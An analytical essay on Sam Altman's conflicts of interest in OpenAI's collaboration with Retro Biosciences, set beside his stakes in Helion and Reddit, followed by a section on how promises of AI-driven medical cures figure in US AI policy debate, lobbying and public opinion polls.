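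### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

A person can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong. Ethics codes often divide these conflicts into actual, potential and apparent ones. A conflict is actual if a person takes part in a decision for others that their private interest could influence. A judge whose brother is on trial in her court has an actual conflict even if she rules fairly. A conflict is potential if the person has the private interest but has not yet had to take part in such a decision. It is apparent if outsiders could reasonably suspect that the interest affected a decision, even if the person stayed out of it.

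Altman has had a potential conflict since 2021, when he put $180 million into Retro while running OpenAI. Once the two companies began to work together, he had an apparent conflict as well. He had an actual conflict only if he took part in the decision to collaborate, and OpenAI has come close to denying that he did. In January 2025 it told Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review that neither company had paid the other, that Altman had played no direct part in the project, and that his other investments never influence its decisions. In its August 2025 report, OpenAI added that its research team had formed the collaboration. Since Retro approached OpenAI first, Retro probably proposed the project and OpenAI's researchers accepted.

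If that account is complete, Altman had no actual conflict at OpenAI. But he could have stayed out of the work and still taken part in the decision to start it, and OpenAI has not said who approved the project or whether its board reviewed it.

Altman was also on Retro's side of the deal. He is a director of the company and meets its chief executive, Joe Betts-LaCroix, every week, so he probably knew about Retro's approach to OpenAI before anyone at OpenAI told him. He was supposed to get good terms for Retro as its director and for OpenAI as its chief executive. When Altman testified about a 2024 deal between OpenAI and Helion Energy, the fusion company he has funded, he said he was "recused from it on both sides". OpenAI has not said whether he stepped aside at Retro too.

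Retro also approached OpenAI at an awkward time, around the beginning of 2024, weeks after OpenAI's board had fired Altman and then taken him back. According to Business Today's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), some of the directors who voted to remove him felt unable to judge how he might gain from deals he made for the company because he had disclosed too little about his startups. OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, so the Retro project may have begun before that policy applied.

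OpenAI's researchers did not need an instruction from Altman to help Retro. The press had reported his investment in March 2023, so the researchers could easily have known that helping Retro meant helping their boss. They may have agreed simply because it was a good project, but outsiders cannot check.

### What the companies gained without a payment

Retro got a protein-design model made largely for its own problem. Two of the model's three lead developers, John Hallman and Aaron Jaech, worked for OpenAI, and the third, Rico Meinl, worked for Retro. To get the same thing on the open market, a startup would have had to hire scarce researchers and pay for the computing. Retro also got the redesigned proteins, but neither company has published the terms. It isn't clear who owns the proteins or whether Retro owes OpenAI anything if they end up in a product.

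The publicity may have been worth more. Regalado pointed out that an association with Altman and OpenAI could raise Retro's profile and help it hire staff and raise money. Betts-LaCroix did not answer when Regalado asked whether Retro was raising money, but it was reportedly trying to raise $1 billion that month. The news that an OpenAI model had beaten human scientists at a problem Retro was working on was therefore well timed. Based on the most recently published value of Altman's stake, each 10% rise in Retro's share price would make the stake worth about $26 million more.

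OpenAI also benefited from the project, which produced its first model focused on biological data and its first public claim that its models could deliver unexpected scientific results. Jaech told Regalado that it was "meant to show that we're serious about contributing to science". A company that builds language models has no obvious way to find out whether the proteins it designs work, and Retro had a laboratory that could test them. OpenAI has since built a business in models for life scientists, and the Retro results are a good advertisement for it.

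The exchange may therefore have been fair or even favorable to OpenAI. That doesn't rule out a conflict of interest, because OpenAI could have offered the same help to another organization. Altos Labs and NewLimit work on reprogramming, as do many university groups, including the one that had just improved SOX2 by about as much without a language model. OpenAI has not said that it compared Retro with any of them before agreeing. A person with no stake in Retro might well have chosen it anyway, since Retro asked first and had a suitable way to test the proteins.

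### The list shown in court

Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Altman over the company's change from a nonprofit to a business. At the trial on May 12, 2026, his lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) reports that Altman's stakes at the end of 2025 included $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro. Those three stakes total about $2.6 billion, a tenth of it in Retro.

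The others were the chip maker Cerebras, the personnel-software company Lattice, the device maker Humane, the AI software company Software Applications, the social media company Reddit, and Formation Bio, which uses AI to develop drugs. Altman had sold his Reddit shares by then.

The seriousness of a conflict depends less on the size of Altman's stake than on how much OpenAI's decisions could change its value. Stripe handles payments for millions of businesses, so a contract with OpenAI would hardly move the price of Altman's shares. OpenAI's $10 billion computing deal with Cerebras could transform that company, but Altman's stake in it was only $3.2 million. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile article on a Chinese financial news site, says the stake grew more than sixfold over the next six months, which would still make it only about $20 million. Retro is different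 because it is small enough for OpenAI's help to matter and Altman was its only funder at the start.

Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI and earned a salary of $66,000 there in 2024. He told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he does the job because he loves it. That may be true, but having no direct equity makes this kind of conflict worse. A chief executive who owns 5% of a company loses five cents for every dollar it overpays a supplier. Altman loses nothing directly when OpenAI overpays, and if he owns a third of the supplier, he gains about 33 cents per dollar. The boards of public companies usually limit their executives' outside investments and pay them partly in shares, which ties most of their wealth to the company.

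Altman doesn't have to sell his shares to benefit from them. According to Business Today, he has pledged startup shares as collateral for a line of credit at JPMorgan and borrowed against them to make more investments. If a startup's valuation rises, its shares can usually support a larger loan. It isn't public whether his Retro shares are among those he pledged.

The list does not show that the collaboration made Altman richer. Wallstreetcn implies that OpenAI's prestige raised Retro's value, but its only evidence is that Altman's stake was worth $258 million, 43% more than the $180 million he put in. An S&P 500 index fund would have gained about 50%, including dividends, between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025. By then, Retro had also started its first human trial, for a drug unconnected with the OpenAI project. Altman may also have put in more money after 2021, in which case part of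 the increase isn't a gain. Isolating OpenAI's effect would require comparing what investors were willing to pay just before the collaboration became public with what they offered just after, and no such figures are available.

The $258 million also predates the May 2026 funding round, which valued Retro at $1.8 billion. If Altman owns 30% of the company, which is only a guess, the list implies a value of $860 million for all of Retro, and his share would be worth $540 million at the May valuation. That increase could have many causes.

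### Helion and Reddit

Helion is by far the largest case. Altman first invested in it in 2015, chaired its board, and put in $375 million in 2021. He now owns roughly a third of it, GeekWire reported from the trial. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. The two companies signed a first agreement on future power in 2024. OpenAI has received no electricity from Helion, which has not yet finished a commercial plant.

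Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of around $35 billion, more than six times the previous one. The deal would have raised the paper value of his own stake from about $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion. According to Business Today, Helion was then running low on cash and late with a promised technical demonstration, and OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that the technology would work. OpenAI declined to invest but signed a separate agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, about as much as 25 Hoover Dams can produce. Helion has cited that agreement to prospective investors. In June 2026 Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion as Sam Altman's Fusion Bet* (2026). Its previous valuation was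 $5.4 billion.

Investors may have had other reasons to pay more, since AI data centers have made every source of electricity more attractive. But Helion's use of the contract supports Regalado's suspicion about Retro, that a young company can gain from OpenAI's name without selling OpenAI anything.

The dispute over Reddit concerns Altman's role in negotiating its deal with OpenAI. His Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million when the company went public in March 2024. Two months later, OpenAI agreed to a $200 million deal for Reddit's data. Reddit's share price rose by roughly 10% the next day, which would have added about $60 million to a holding of that size. Molo accused Altman of an "obvious conflict" in leading the talks. Altman answered that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context.

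When OpenAI announced the Reddit deal, it disclosed that Altman was a shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent directors had approved it. All of that can be true even though Altman was involved in the negotiations, but readers would not have known from the announcement that he was. OpenAI's note about Retro is a similarly brief disclosure, so it may also be incomplete. Unlike the Reddit announcement, it doesn't mention any approval by independent directors.

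| | Retro | Helion | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's stake | $258 million at the end of 2025 | About $1.65 billion at the end of 2025 | Over $600 million in March 2024; sold by the end of 2025 |
| What OpenAI provided | A custom model, staff time and publicity | Agreements on future power, but no purchases so far | $200 million data deal |
| Altman's part | None directly in the work, according to OpenAI; a director of Retro | Proposed working together and later a $500 million investment; on Helion's board until March 2026 | Took part in the negotiations |
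| Reported safeguard | Public disclosure | Recusal from the decision and from final approval | Board approval of the final terms |

Altman is known to have done less for Retro than for Helion or Reddit, and far less money was at stake than with Helion. But the Retro deal has the least evidence of independent review.

### What recusal leaves out

Altman's defense is that he stayed out of the decisions that mattered. He said his recusal over Helion covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", and that he had not signed the 2024 agreement. He said other people were in the room with him during the Reddit talks and that the board was to approve any final terms, and he called this arrangement a "standard corporate recusal". A Helion spokesperson said Altman had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI and had left Helion's board in March 2026 so that the companies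 could explore working together.

This defense is reasonable but limited. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives considerable protection to a deal approved by fully informed directors who have no stake in it. Altman also has shares in hundreds of startups, and OpenAI would hurt itself if it ruled out deals with all of them. In the case where he stood to gain most, OpenAI turned down his proposal.

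Recusal normally means staying out of a decision, but by his own account Altman stepped out only at the end. He suggested Helion to the board, argued for it, and took part in negotiations with Reddit. By the time directors vote on a deal, someone has already chosen the partner, settled most of the terms and dropped the alternatives. The directors can still reject the deal, but they will rarely hear about a better one.

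A chief executive who recuses himself also leaves the decision to people whose careers depend on him. Some OpenAI employees avoided an internal channel for discussing the Helion investment because they feared their messages would end up in court. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, owns a percentage of Altman's family fund and stakes in two startups that Altman has backed, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026). If Brockman decided in Altman's place, the decision might not be independent.

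Some conflicts are outside OpenAI's control. Business Today reports that Altman asked the Japanese investment group SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalizing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank was free to refuse, but it had a good reason to keep him happy. OpenAI had no decision to make about the request, so recusal could not have addressed the conflict.

Retro could face a similar conflict with the OpenAI Foundation, which funds research on Alzheimer's, the disease Retro's first drug is meant to treat. Altman was a director of the foundation when it made its $25 billion pledge. There is no report that Retro has received or asked for any of this money. If it did, Altman would be a director of both the applicant and the donor.

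### Congress, the states and the court

On May 8, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether people use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of startups they have a stake in. He asked for a briefing by May 22 from the officer who oversees OpenAI's audit committee, which reviews conflicts involving directors and executives, and for all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, by the same date. The letter relies on press reports and focuses on Helion; Retro does not appear in it. The House committee doesn't seem to have published any findings since.

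Four days later ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", as quoted in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They were also concerned that states would become "forced buyers", because state pension funds hold pooled investments that would probably have to include OpenAI once it was public, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). The SEC declined to comment.

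The attorneys general asked for OpenAI's filings to cover all of Altman's investments in companies that deal with it or might later. They also wanted the filings to list every transaction in which he had sought OpenAI's money or business for such a company, and to explain how the board handled each one, even if it said no. Columbia Gorge News lists two further requests, for what the old board found about his candor in 2023 and for how OpenAI would manage his conflicts after a stock market listing. Several of these requests would cover Retro.

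Musk's lawsuit sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, but on May 18 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot, Fortune (2026) reported. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, so they did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves or whether Altman had handled his conflicts properly. Musk said he would appeal and insisted that both men had plainly enriched themselves.

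The trial is the best source on Altman's investments, even though Musk owns a rival AI company and had a strong motive to discredit Altman. The holdings came from financial disclosures in the case, and Altman explained his recusals under oath.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved OpenAI's restructuring on condition that the foundation continue to operate as a genuine nonprofit. A July article in Fortune (2026) reports that his office confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, but does not say that it covers Altman's investments. The article also criticizes the lack of an independent appraisal of whether the nonprofit received fair value for the assets it gave up in the restructuring, a transaction thousands of times larger than anything OpenAI did for Retro.

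### Why Calico raises fewer questions

Suppose Altman owns 30% of Retro and OpenAI does $10 million of free work for it. OpenAI's owners would bear the cost, and about $3 million of the benefit would go to Altman. If DeepMind did free work for Calico, no executive could move wealth from shareholders to himself that way, because Alphabet owns both companies and its shareholders would bear the cost and own most of the benefit in the same proportions.

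Common ownership doesn't remove every conflict. Alphabet could favor its own interests over those of AbbVie, Calico's partner. Demis Hassabis runs both DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, which took money from outside investors in 2025, so he too could have to decide how much one company should do for the other. Alphabet may also keep its best biology models from rival drug makers. That last problem is about competition, though, and Alphabet's shareholders know that it owns these companies.

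### Safeguards and the missing prospectus

When a company deals with a business that its chief executive partly owns, it should disclose his interest, have people with no stake approve the deal, put the terms in writing, and offer rival firms the same chance if it can. OpenAI only partly disclosed Altman's interest in Retro. It called him an investor but left out the size of his investment and his seat on Retro's board.

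There is no record of independent directors approving the project. A project with the chief executive's own company is unusual enough to warrant a brief review by the audit committee, even if the board can't review every small research project. The companies presumably have a written agreement, since they had to settle who could use the proteins, but they haven't released it.

Retro had GPT-4b micro largely to itself from the start. OpenAI narrowed that advantage when it released a newer life-sciences model more widely in September 2026, but by then Retro had a head start of well over a year. The conflict would have been much less troubling if OpenAI had invited several laboratories to propose projects in 2024 and picked Retro from among them.

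A public prospectus, like the one in Anthropic's October filing, could answer some of these questions. *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed a draft confidentially in June 2026. Wallstreetcn, citing a report by The Information, says that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter went to "related parties", and that its revenue from them reached $758 million, twelve times as much as a year earlier. These figures reveal little about Altman, because accountants also count large shareholders as related parties, such as Microsoft, which sells computing to OpenAI.

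The draft has to become public at least 15 days before OpenAI starts marketing its shares, and Altman has put the listing off until 2027, as Garfinkle reported. American rules will then require OpenAI to describe its procedures for reviewing deals with insiders, which it has never published. It will also have to describe transactions of more than $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, generally going back three financial years. For a 2027 listing, that period would start in January 2024, about when the Retro project began. If the listing slipped to 2028, OpenAI could leave out all transactions from 2024, including the Reddit deal and the first agreement with Helion.

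Retro might not appear even in a 2027 prospectus. OpenAI could argue that an unpaid collaboration involves no amount, or it could count the computing and a year of its researchers' time, which almost certainly cost far more than $120,000. The rules don't require OpenAI to list proposals its board rejected, so the prospectus could also omit the proposed $500 million for Helion unless the SEC insists on what the attorneys general requested.

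The most useful disclosure would be a dated record of who approved the Retro project and what they knew. If independent directors approved it in early 2024, on terms that left OpenAI free to help Retro's competitors, the apparent conflict would mostly disappear. The conflict was real if Altman suggested that Retro approach OpenAI or encouraged his researchers to say yes.

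## How promises of cures affect the debate on AI policy

OpenAI's work with Retro Biosciences may have raised the price of one company's shares. Promises of cures could help the whole AI industry if they make voters and politicians more willing to accept the risks of advanced AI. Critics often assume they do, but polls show little evidence that hope for cures makes people want faster AI development. Although AI leaders make such promises in front of politicians, the industry's lobbying and election advertising seem to rely much more on arguments about jobs and competition with China.

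### From the White House to Congress

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced the Stargate data-center project at the White House with Sam Altman, Larry Ellison and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son. "We will see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate," Altman said, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Joint AI Venture With Oracle And SoftBank*. Ellison named a cancer vaccine as one of the most exciting things his company was working on, according to The Federalist's *Trump Announces $500B AI Infrastructure Plan That Could Help Cure Cancer* (2025). He described a process in which a blood test would detect cancer early, AI would then design a vaccine for the individual patient, and a robot would make it in about 48 hours.

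The Daily Beast reported that Trump had prompted Altman to talk about the medical hopes, so the remark may have been less of a planned sales pitch than it looks. According to PBS, construction had already begun, so the remark can't have decided whether the project went ahead. It also didn't loosen the rules on AI safety, since Trump had revoked President Biden's main order on the subject the day before.

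His administration then made similar promises. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prioritizes Harnessing American AI Innovation to Unlock Cures* (2025) describes a September 2025 order to use AI to "unlock cures for pediatric cancer". A month later the Department of Energy announced a $1 billion supercomputer partnership with the chip maker AMD. Energy Secretary Chris Wright hoped it would help turn most cancers into "manageable conditions" within five to eight years.

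Promises of cures are less prominent in arguments against regulation, where they would matter most. In May 2025 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked a House subcommittee for a moratorium on state regulation of AI. He listed "diminished health and well-being" among the consequences of the states' bills but named no disease or treatment, and his footnote cites an introduction to his own essays on AI and public health. Most of the testimony is about startups, Europe and China. That September he testified to another subcommittee (Thierer, 2025), and his opening summary of what was at stake covered competitiveness, national security, growth, small business and "human flourishing", but not health. By then the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

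Other groups are more explicit about medicine. The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* says that AI "holds the promise to help cure diseases that cut American lives short". *AI in Action* (2026), part of a public campaign by the technology lobby group TechNet, lists health care first among the problems that AI could help solve. Its first example is a modest one, a service in Utah that renews prescriptions.

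In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowdown of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI that was blocked from existing could have prevented them. Andreessen has since become one of the main funders of Leading the Future, a political network that supports a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws.

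### Election ads about other things

Two more of the network's backers have ties to longevity. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has spoken of death becoming a choice, and Joe Lonsdale's firm has invested in Life Biosciences. Yet the ads that reporters have described don't mention longer lives, and many don't mention AI. One that ran before the Texas primary in March 2026 promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior". Its only reference to technology was a claim that investing in it would help "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). NBC News found that AI-funded groups paid for ads about immigration enforcement, Trump and health care.

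Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the network, openly campaigns for AI. The network's leaders promised that it would "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities" (Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025)). In May 2026 the two organizations were presenting AI to voters as an economic benefit and planned to spend $140 million on the midterm elections (Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026)). Late that summer Build American AI had about $50 million and was preparing a campaign in favor of data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin (Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026)).

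Campaigns this large usually test their messages before paying to run them, so the choice to focus on jobs and China is weak evidence that cures persuade fewer of the voters these groups want to reach. Some ads about cures may have gone unnoticed, since digital ads often go to narrow audiences. Researchers could count how many ads mention medicine in *Elections 2026* (2026), a library of ads compiled by Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry.

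AI leaders who promise cures don't always oppose regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has forecast medical advances, but in February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation and competes with Leading the Future.

### Longevity advocates and drug rules

The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives (A4LI), a lobbying group whose sponsors include Retro, concentrates on drugs. It wants more federal money for aging research, clear standards for approving longevity drugs and a national goal for healthy life expectancy, but its goals don't include faster AI. Its *Petition to Establish the Advanced Approval Pathway for Longevity Medicines (AAPLM)* asks for a special approval track and for priority review vouchers, which let a company get a quicker decision on another drug or sell that right. *Drive Aging Research Gains by Supporting the Implementation of NIHLAR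 & AAPLM*, by the group's founder, Dylan Livingston, suggests using new measures of success, and computer models that shorten trials, to cut development times.

These ideas have reached policymakers in Washington. A4LI (2026) says it helped relaunch a group of members of Congress interested in longevity science. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, which supports the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), brought developers and regulators together on May 27, 2026, to discuss how aging drugs could win approval, according to the foundation's *A Roadmap to FDA Approval for Longevity Drugs*.

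Longevity advocates also had an ally near the top of the health department. Jim O'Neill represented Peter Thiel's interests on the board of the SENS Research Foundation for more than a decade and served as its chief executive. He was deputy secretary of Health and Human Services from June 2025 to February 2026, and also ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the last six months of his term, according to Foresight Institute's *Jim ONeill*. Livingston told Hamzelou that O'Neill was "kind of one of us" (*Meet Jim O’Neill, the longevity enthusiast*, 2025).

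In a 2014 talk, O'Neill proposed that the FDA approve drugs once their makers had shown them to be safe. "Let's prove efficacy after they've been legalized," he said. Companies could then sell a drug after Phase 1. According to 2010 estimates from Eli Lilly, about 22% of drugs that pass Phase 1 go on to win approval. So nearly four in five of the drugs sold under O'Neill's plan would be drugs that never reach the market today, mostly because they don't work well enough or turn out to be harmful. Patients could learn which drugs were safe and effective only if companies kept running proper trials after sales began. For a drug meant to slow aging, those trials could take a decade.

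O'Neill could not have made this change alone. The legal scholar Patricia Zettler told Hamzelou that the FDA cannot lawfully approve a drug without evidence that it works, unless Congress changes the law. States have more freedom with unapproved treatments. Under Montana's new laws, which A4LI lobbied for, anyone can get a treatment that has been through Phase 1 trials.

In the same talk, O'Neill said that in an earlier job at the department he had stopped the FDA from treating an algorithm as a medical device. This was the closest he came to discussing AI policy in that account, and it concerned medical software, years before today's AI. Looser rules of that kind could bring AI products into clinics sooner but would hardly affect how fast OpenAI trains its models.

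Having an ally in government didn't protect aging research from cuts. The Trump administration had ended more than a thousand research grants by mid-2025, and Livingston thought it was a bad time to push for a new national institute on aging. O'Neill's career has also stalled. On November 18, 2026, a Senate committee called off a vote on his nomination to lead the National Science Foundation. The committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, was concerned that O'Neill "did not do enough to stand up for science", according to SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026).

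ArentFox Schiff's *ARPA-H Emerges as Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding and Staffing Fluctuations* reports that ARPA-H, the agency funding better measures of aging, has turned towards chronic disease and AI that speeds up treatments. It has also ended a program on AI for medical imaging. Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H director eyes future beyond vaccines, 'winning the biotech race' against China* quotes the agency's director, Alicia Jackson, as saying that making Americans biologically one year younger could create $38 trillion in value through saved health care costs. That would be more than seven years of US health spending. The figure matches one in a 2021 study co-written by David Sinclair, but the study estimated what longer, healthier lives would be worth to the people living them. Most of that value is not money that a health service could save.

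### What the public hopes for

Americans are more hopeful about AI in medicine than in most other fields. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 44% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 24% for schools, 23% for jobs and 21% for the economy. Among AI experts, 84% expected a positive effect on medical care. The promise of better medical care is probably the industry's best argument for AI, although fewer than half of the public expects AI to deliver it.

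Hope for medical benefits from AI doesn't seem to make people less worried about lax regulation. In Pew's survey, experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect these benefits, but about as likely to worry that the government would regulate AI too little (56%, against 58% of the public). The comparison is loose, because experts differ from the public in many ways besides their hopes for medicine.

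An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in September 2026 found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said this of promoting innovation. The reported priorities don't include medicine, so the poll can't show whether people who hope for cures are less worried about the speed of AI development.

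Some overlap is certain, though. In another Pew survey, from June 2025, 66% said AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines. If 66% of a population hold one view and 64% hold another, at least 30% must hold both. Opinions may have shifted in the 15 months between the polls, but it seems safe to say that tens of millions of Americans both want AI to help find drugs and think it is moving too fast.

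A poll that Leading the Future commissioned in May 2026 looks more favorable to the industry, with 52% of Americans expecting AI to have a positive effect and 36% a negative one. This is compatible with the AP-NORC result, since someone can expect a technology to do good and still want it to arrive more slowly. In a 2025 Gallup survey that posed the choice more directly, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI down, and 9% preferred speed. The question didn't mention cures that a slowdown might postpone, and some people might have answered differently if it had.

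Promises of longer life appeal to the public less than promises of cures. When Pew asked in 2013 about treatments that would slow aging and let people live to at least 120, 56% said they would not want them and 38% said they would, though 68% thought most other people would. Fears about poor health in old age probably explain part of the reluctance. In a 2016 survey, a large majority wanted to live to 120 or beyond if guaranteed physical and mental health. Joe Betts-LaCroix, who later co-founded Retro, was one of the researchers, but the question's wording would probably have affected the answers no matter who asked it. These answers may help explain why Amodei now talks to the public more about cancer and Alzheimer's than about living to 150.

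To find out whether a promise changes minds, researchers have to give different messages to similar people. In a 2025 study with 10,800 participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used a similar method to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. They showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. The study did not test whether people would accept a higher risk of extinction in return for a cure.

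A survey experiment could test fairly cheaply whether promises of cures change public opinion on AI policy. Researchers could tell one group that AI may cure most cancers, give a second group the same message plus an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and tell a third group nothing. They would then ask everyone whether AI was developing too fast and how long a delay they would accept. With about 1,500 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points from the current 64%. They should ask again some weeks later, because the effects of a single message often fade. The effect on politicians would be much harder to measure, because they hear many of these promises in private.

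### Weighing cures against catastrophe

Arguments based on promises of cures often contain mistakes, such as crediting superintelligence with what specialized tools can do. At the Stargate launch, Ellison attributed the prospect of a cancer vaccine to tools from Altman and Son, whose companies were about to spend $500 billion on computing for general AI. But Moderna and Merck had been testing personalized cancer vaccines for years. They sequence a patient's tumor, use a specialized algorithm to choose up to 34 of its mutations, and make mRNA that trains the immune system to attack cells carrying them. In December 2022, two years before Stargate, the companies announced that adding the vaccine to a standard drug had cut the risk of recurrence or death by 44% in a trial with 157 melanoma patients.

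More computing could improve such vaccines, but researchers may need data more. Fortune's *The U.S. just bet $1 billion* (2025) quotes the biologist Trey Ideker, who said of the Department of Energy's supercomputers that cancer research is "more data-limited". He wanted the government to spend just as heavily on collecting and linking patient data. General models have also begun to design proteins, which is a reason not to assume that specialized tools can do everything. Anyone who cites a cure as a reason to build superintelligence should estimate how much sooner the cure would come that way, and a vaccine already in trials adds little to the case.

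In his manifesto, Andreessen counts the people who would die because of a delay, but not those who might die because of haste. Fewer than 1% of people die in a year. If haste brought a superintelligence that ended all death a year earlier, but added one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone, it would on average kill more people than it saved.

Some arguments for speed avoid this omission. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) accepts a "moderate existential risk" because, as Bostrom also points out, everyone will die if no one builds advanced AI. The post argues that a pause now would scare off investors and that AI development might take a very long time to recover. Readers can dispute the size of the risk and the forecast about investors because the post includes both in its argument.

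Some people who want to slow AI come close to the error of dismissing the harm of delay. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. She also thinks a halted AI industry is unlikely to stay halted for an extremely long time. Her comparison is reasonable if the danger is large, the delay is short or future generations count for a lot. But suppose that superintelligence would end disease and aging, and that a ten-year delay lowered the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The delay would then cause several times as many deaths among people now alive as it prevented.

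Critics of the industry make another mistake when they dismiss a medical benefit because the person promising it stands to profit. Émile Torres calls Amodei's promise to cure diseases marketing. It may be, but that doesn't determine whether Anthropic's software helps biologists find drugs. Moderna and Merck could make billions from their vaccine, yet the melanoma patients who received it still relapsed less often. Medicine has long dealt with the profit motive by requiring companies to test their drugs in controlled trials, and the same standard would suit AI companies' medical claims. Warnings about AI shouldn't be dismissed for self-interest either. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but they also think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.
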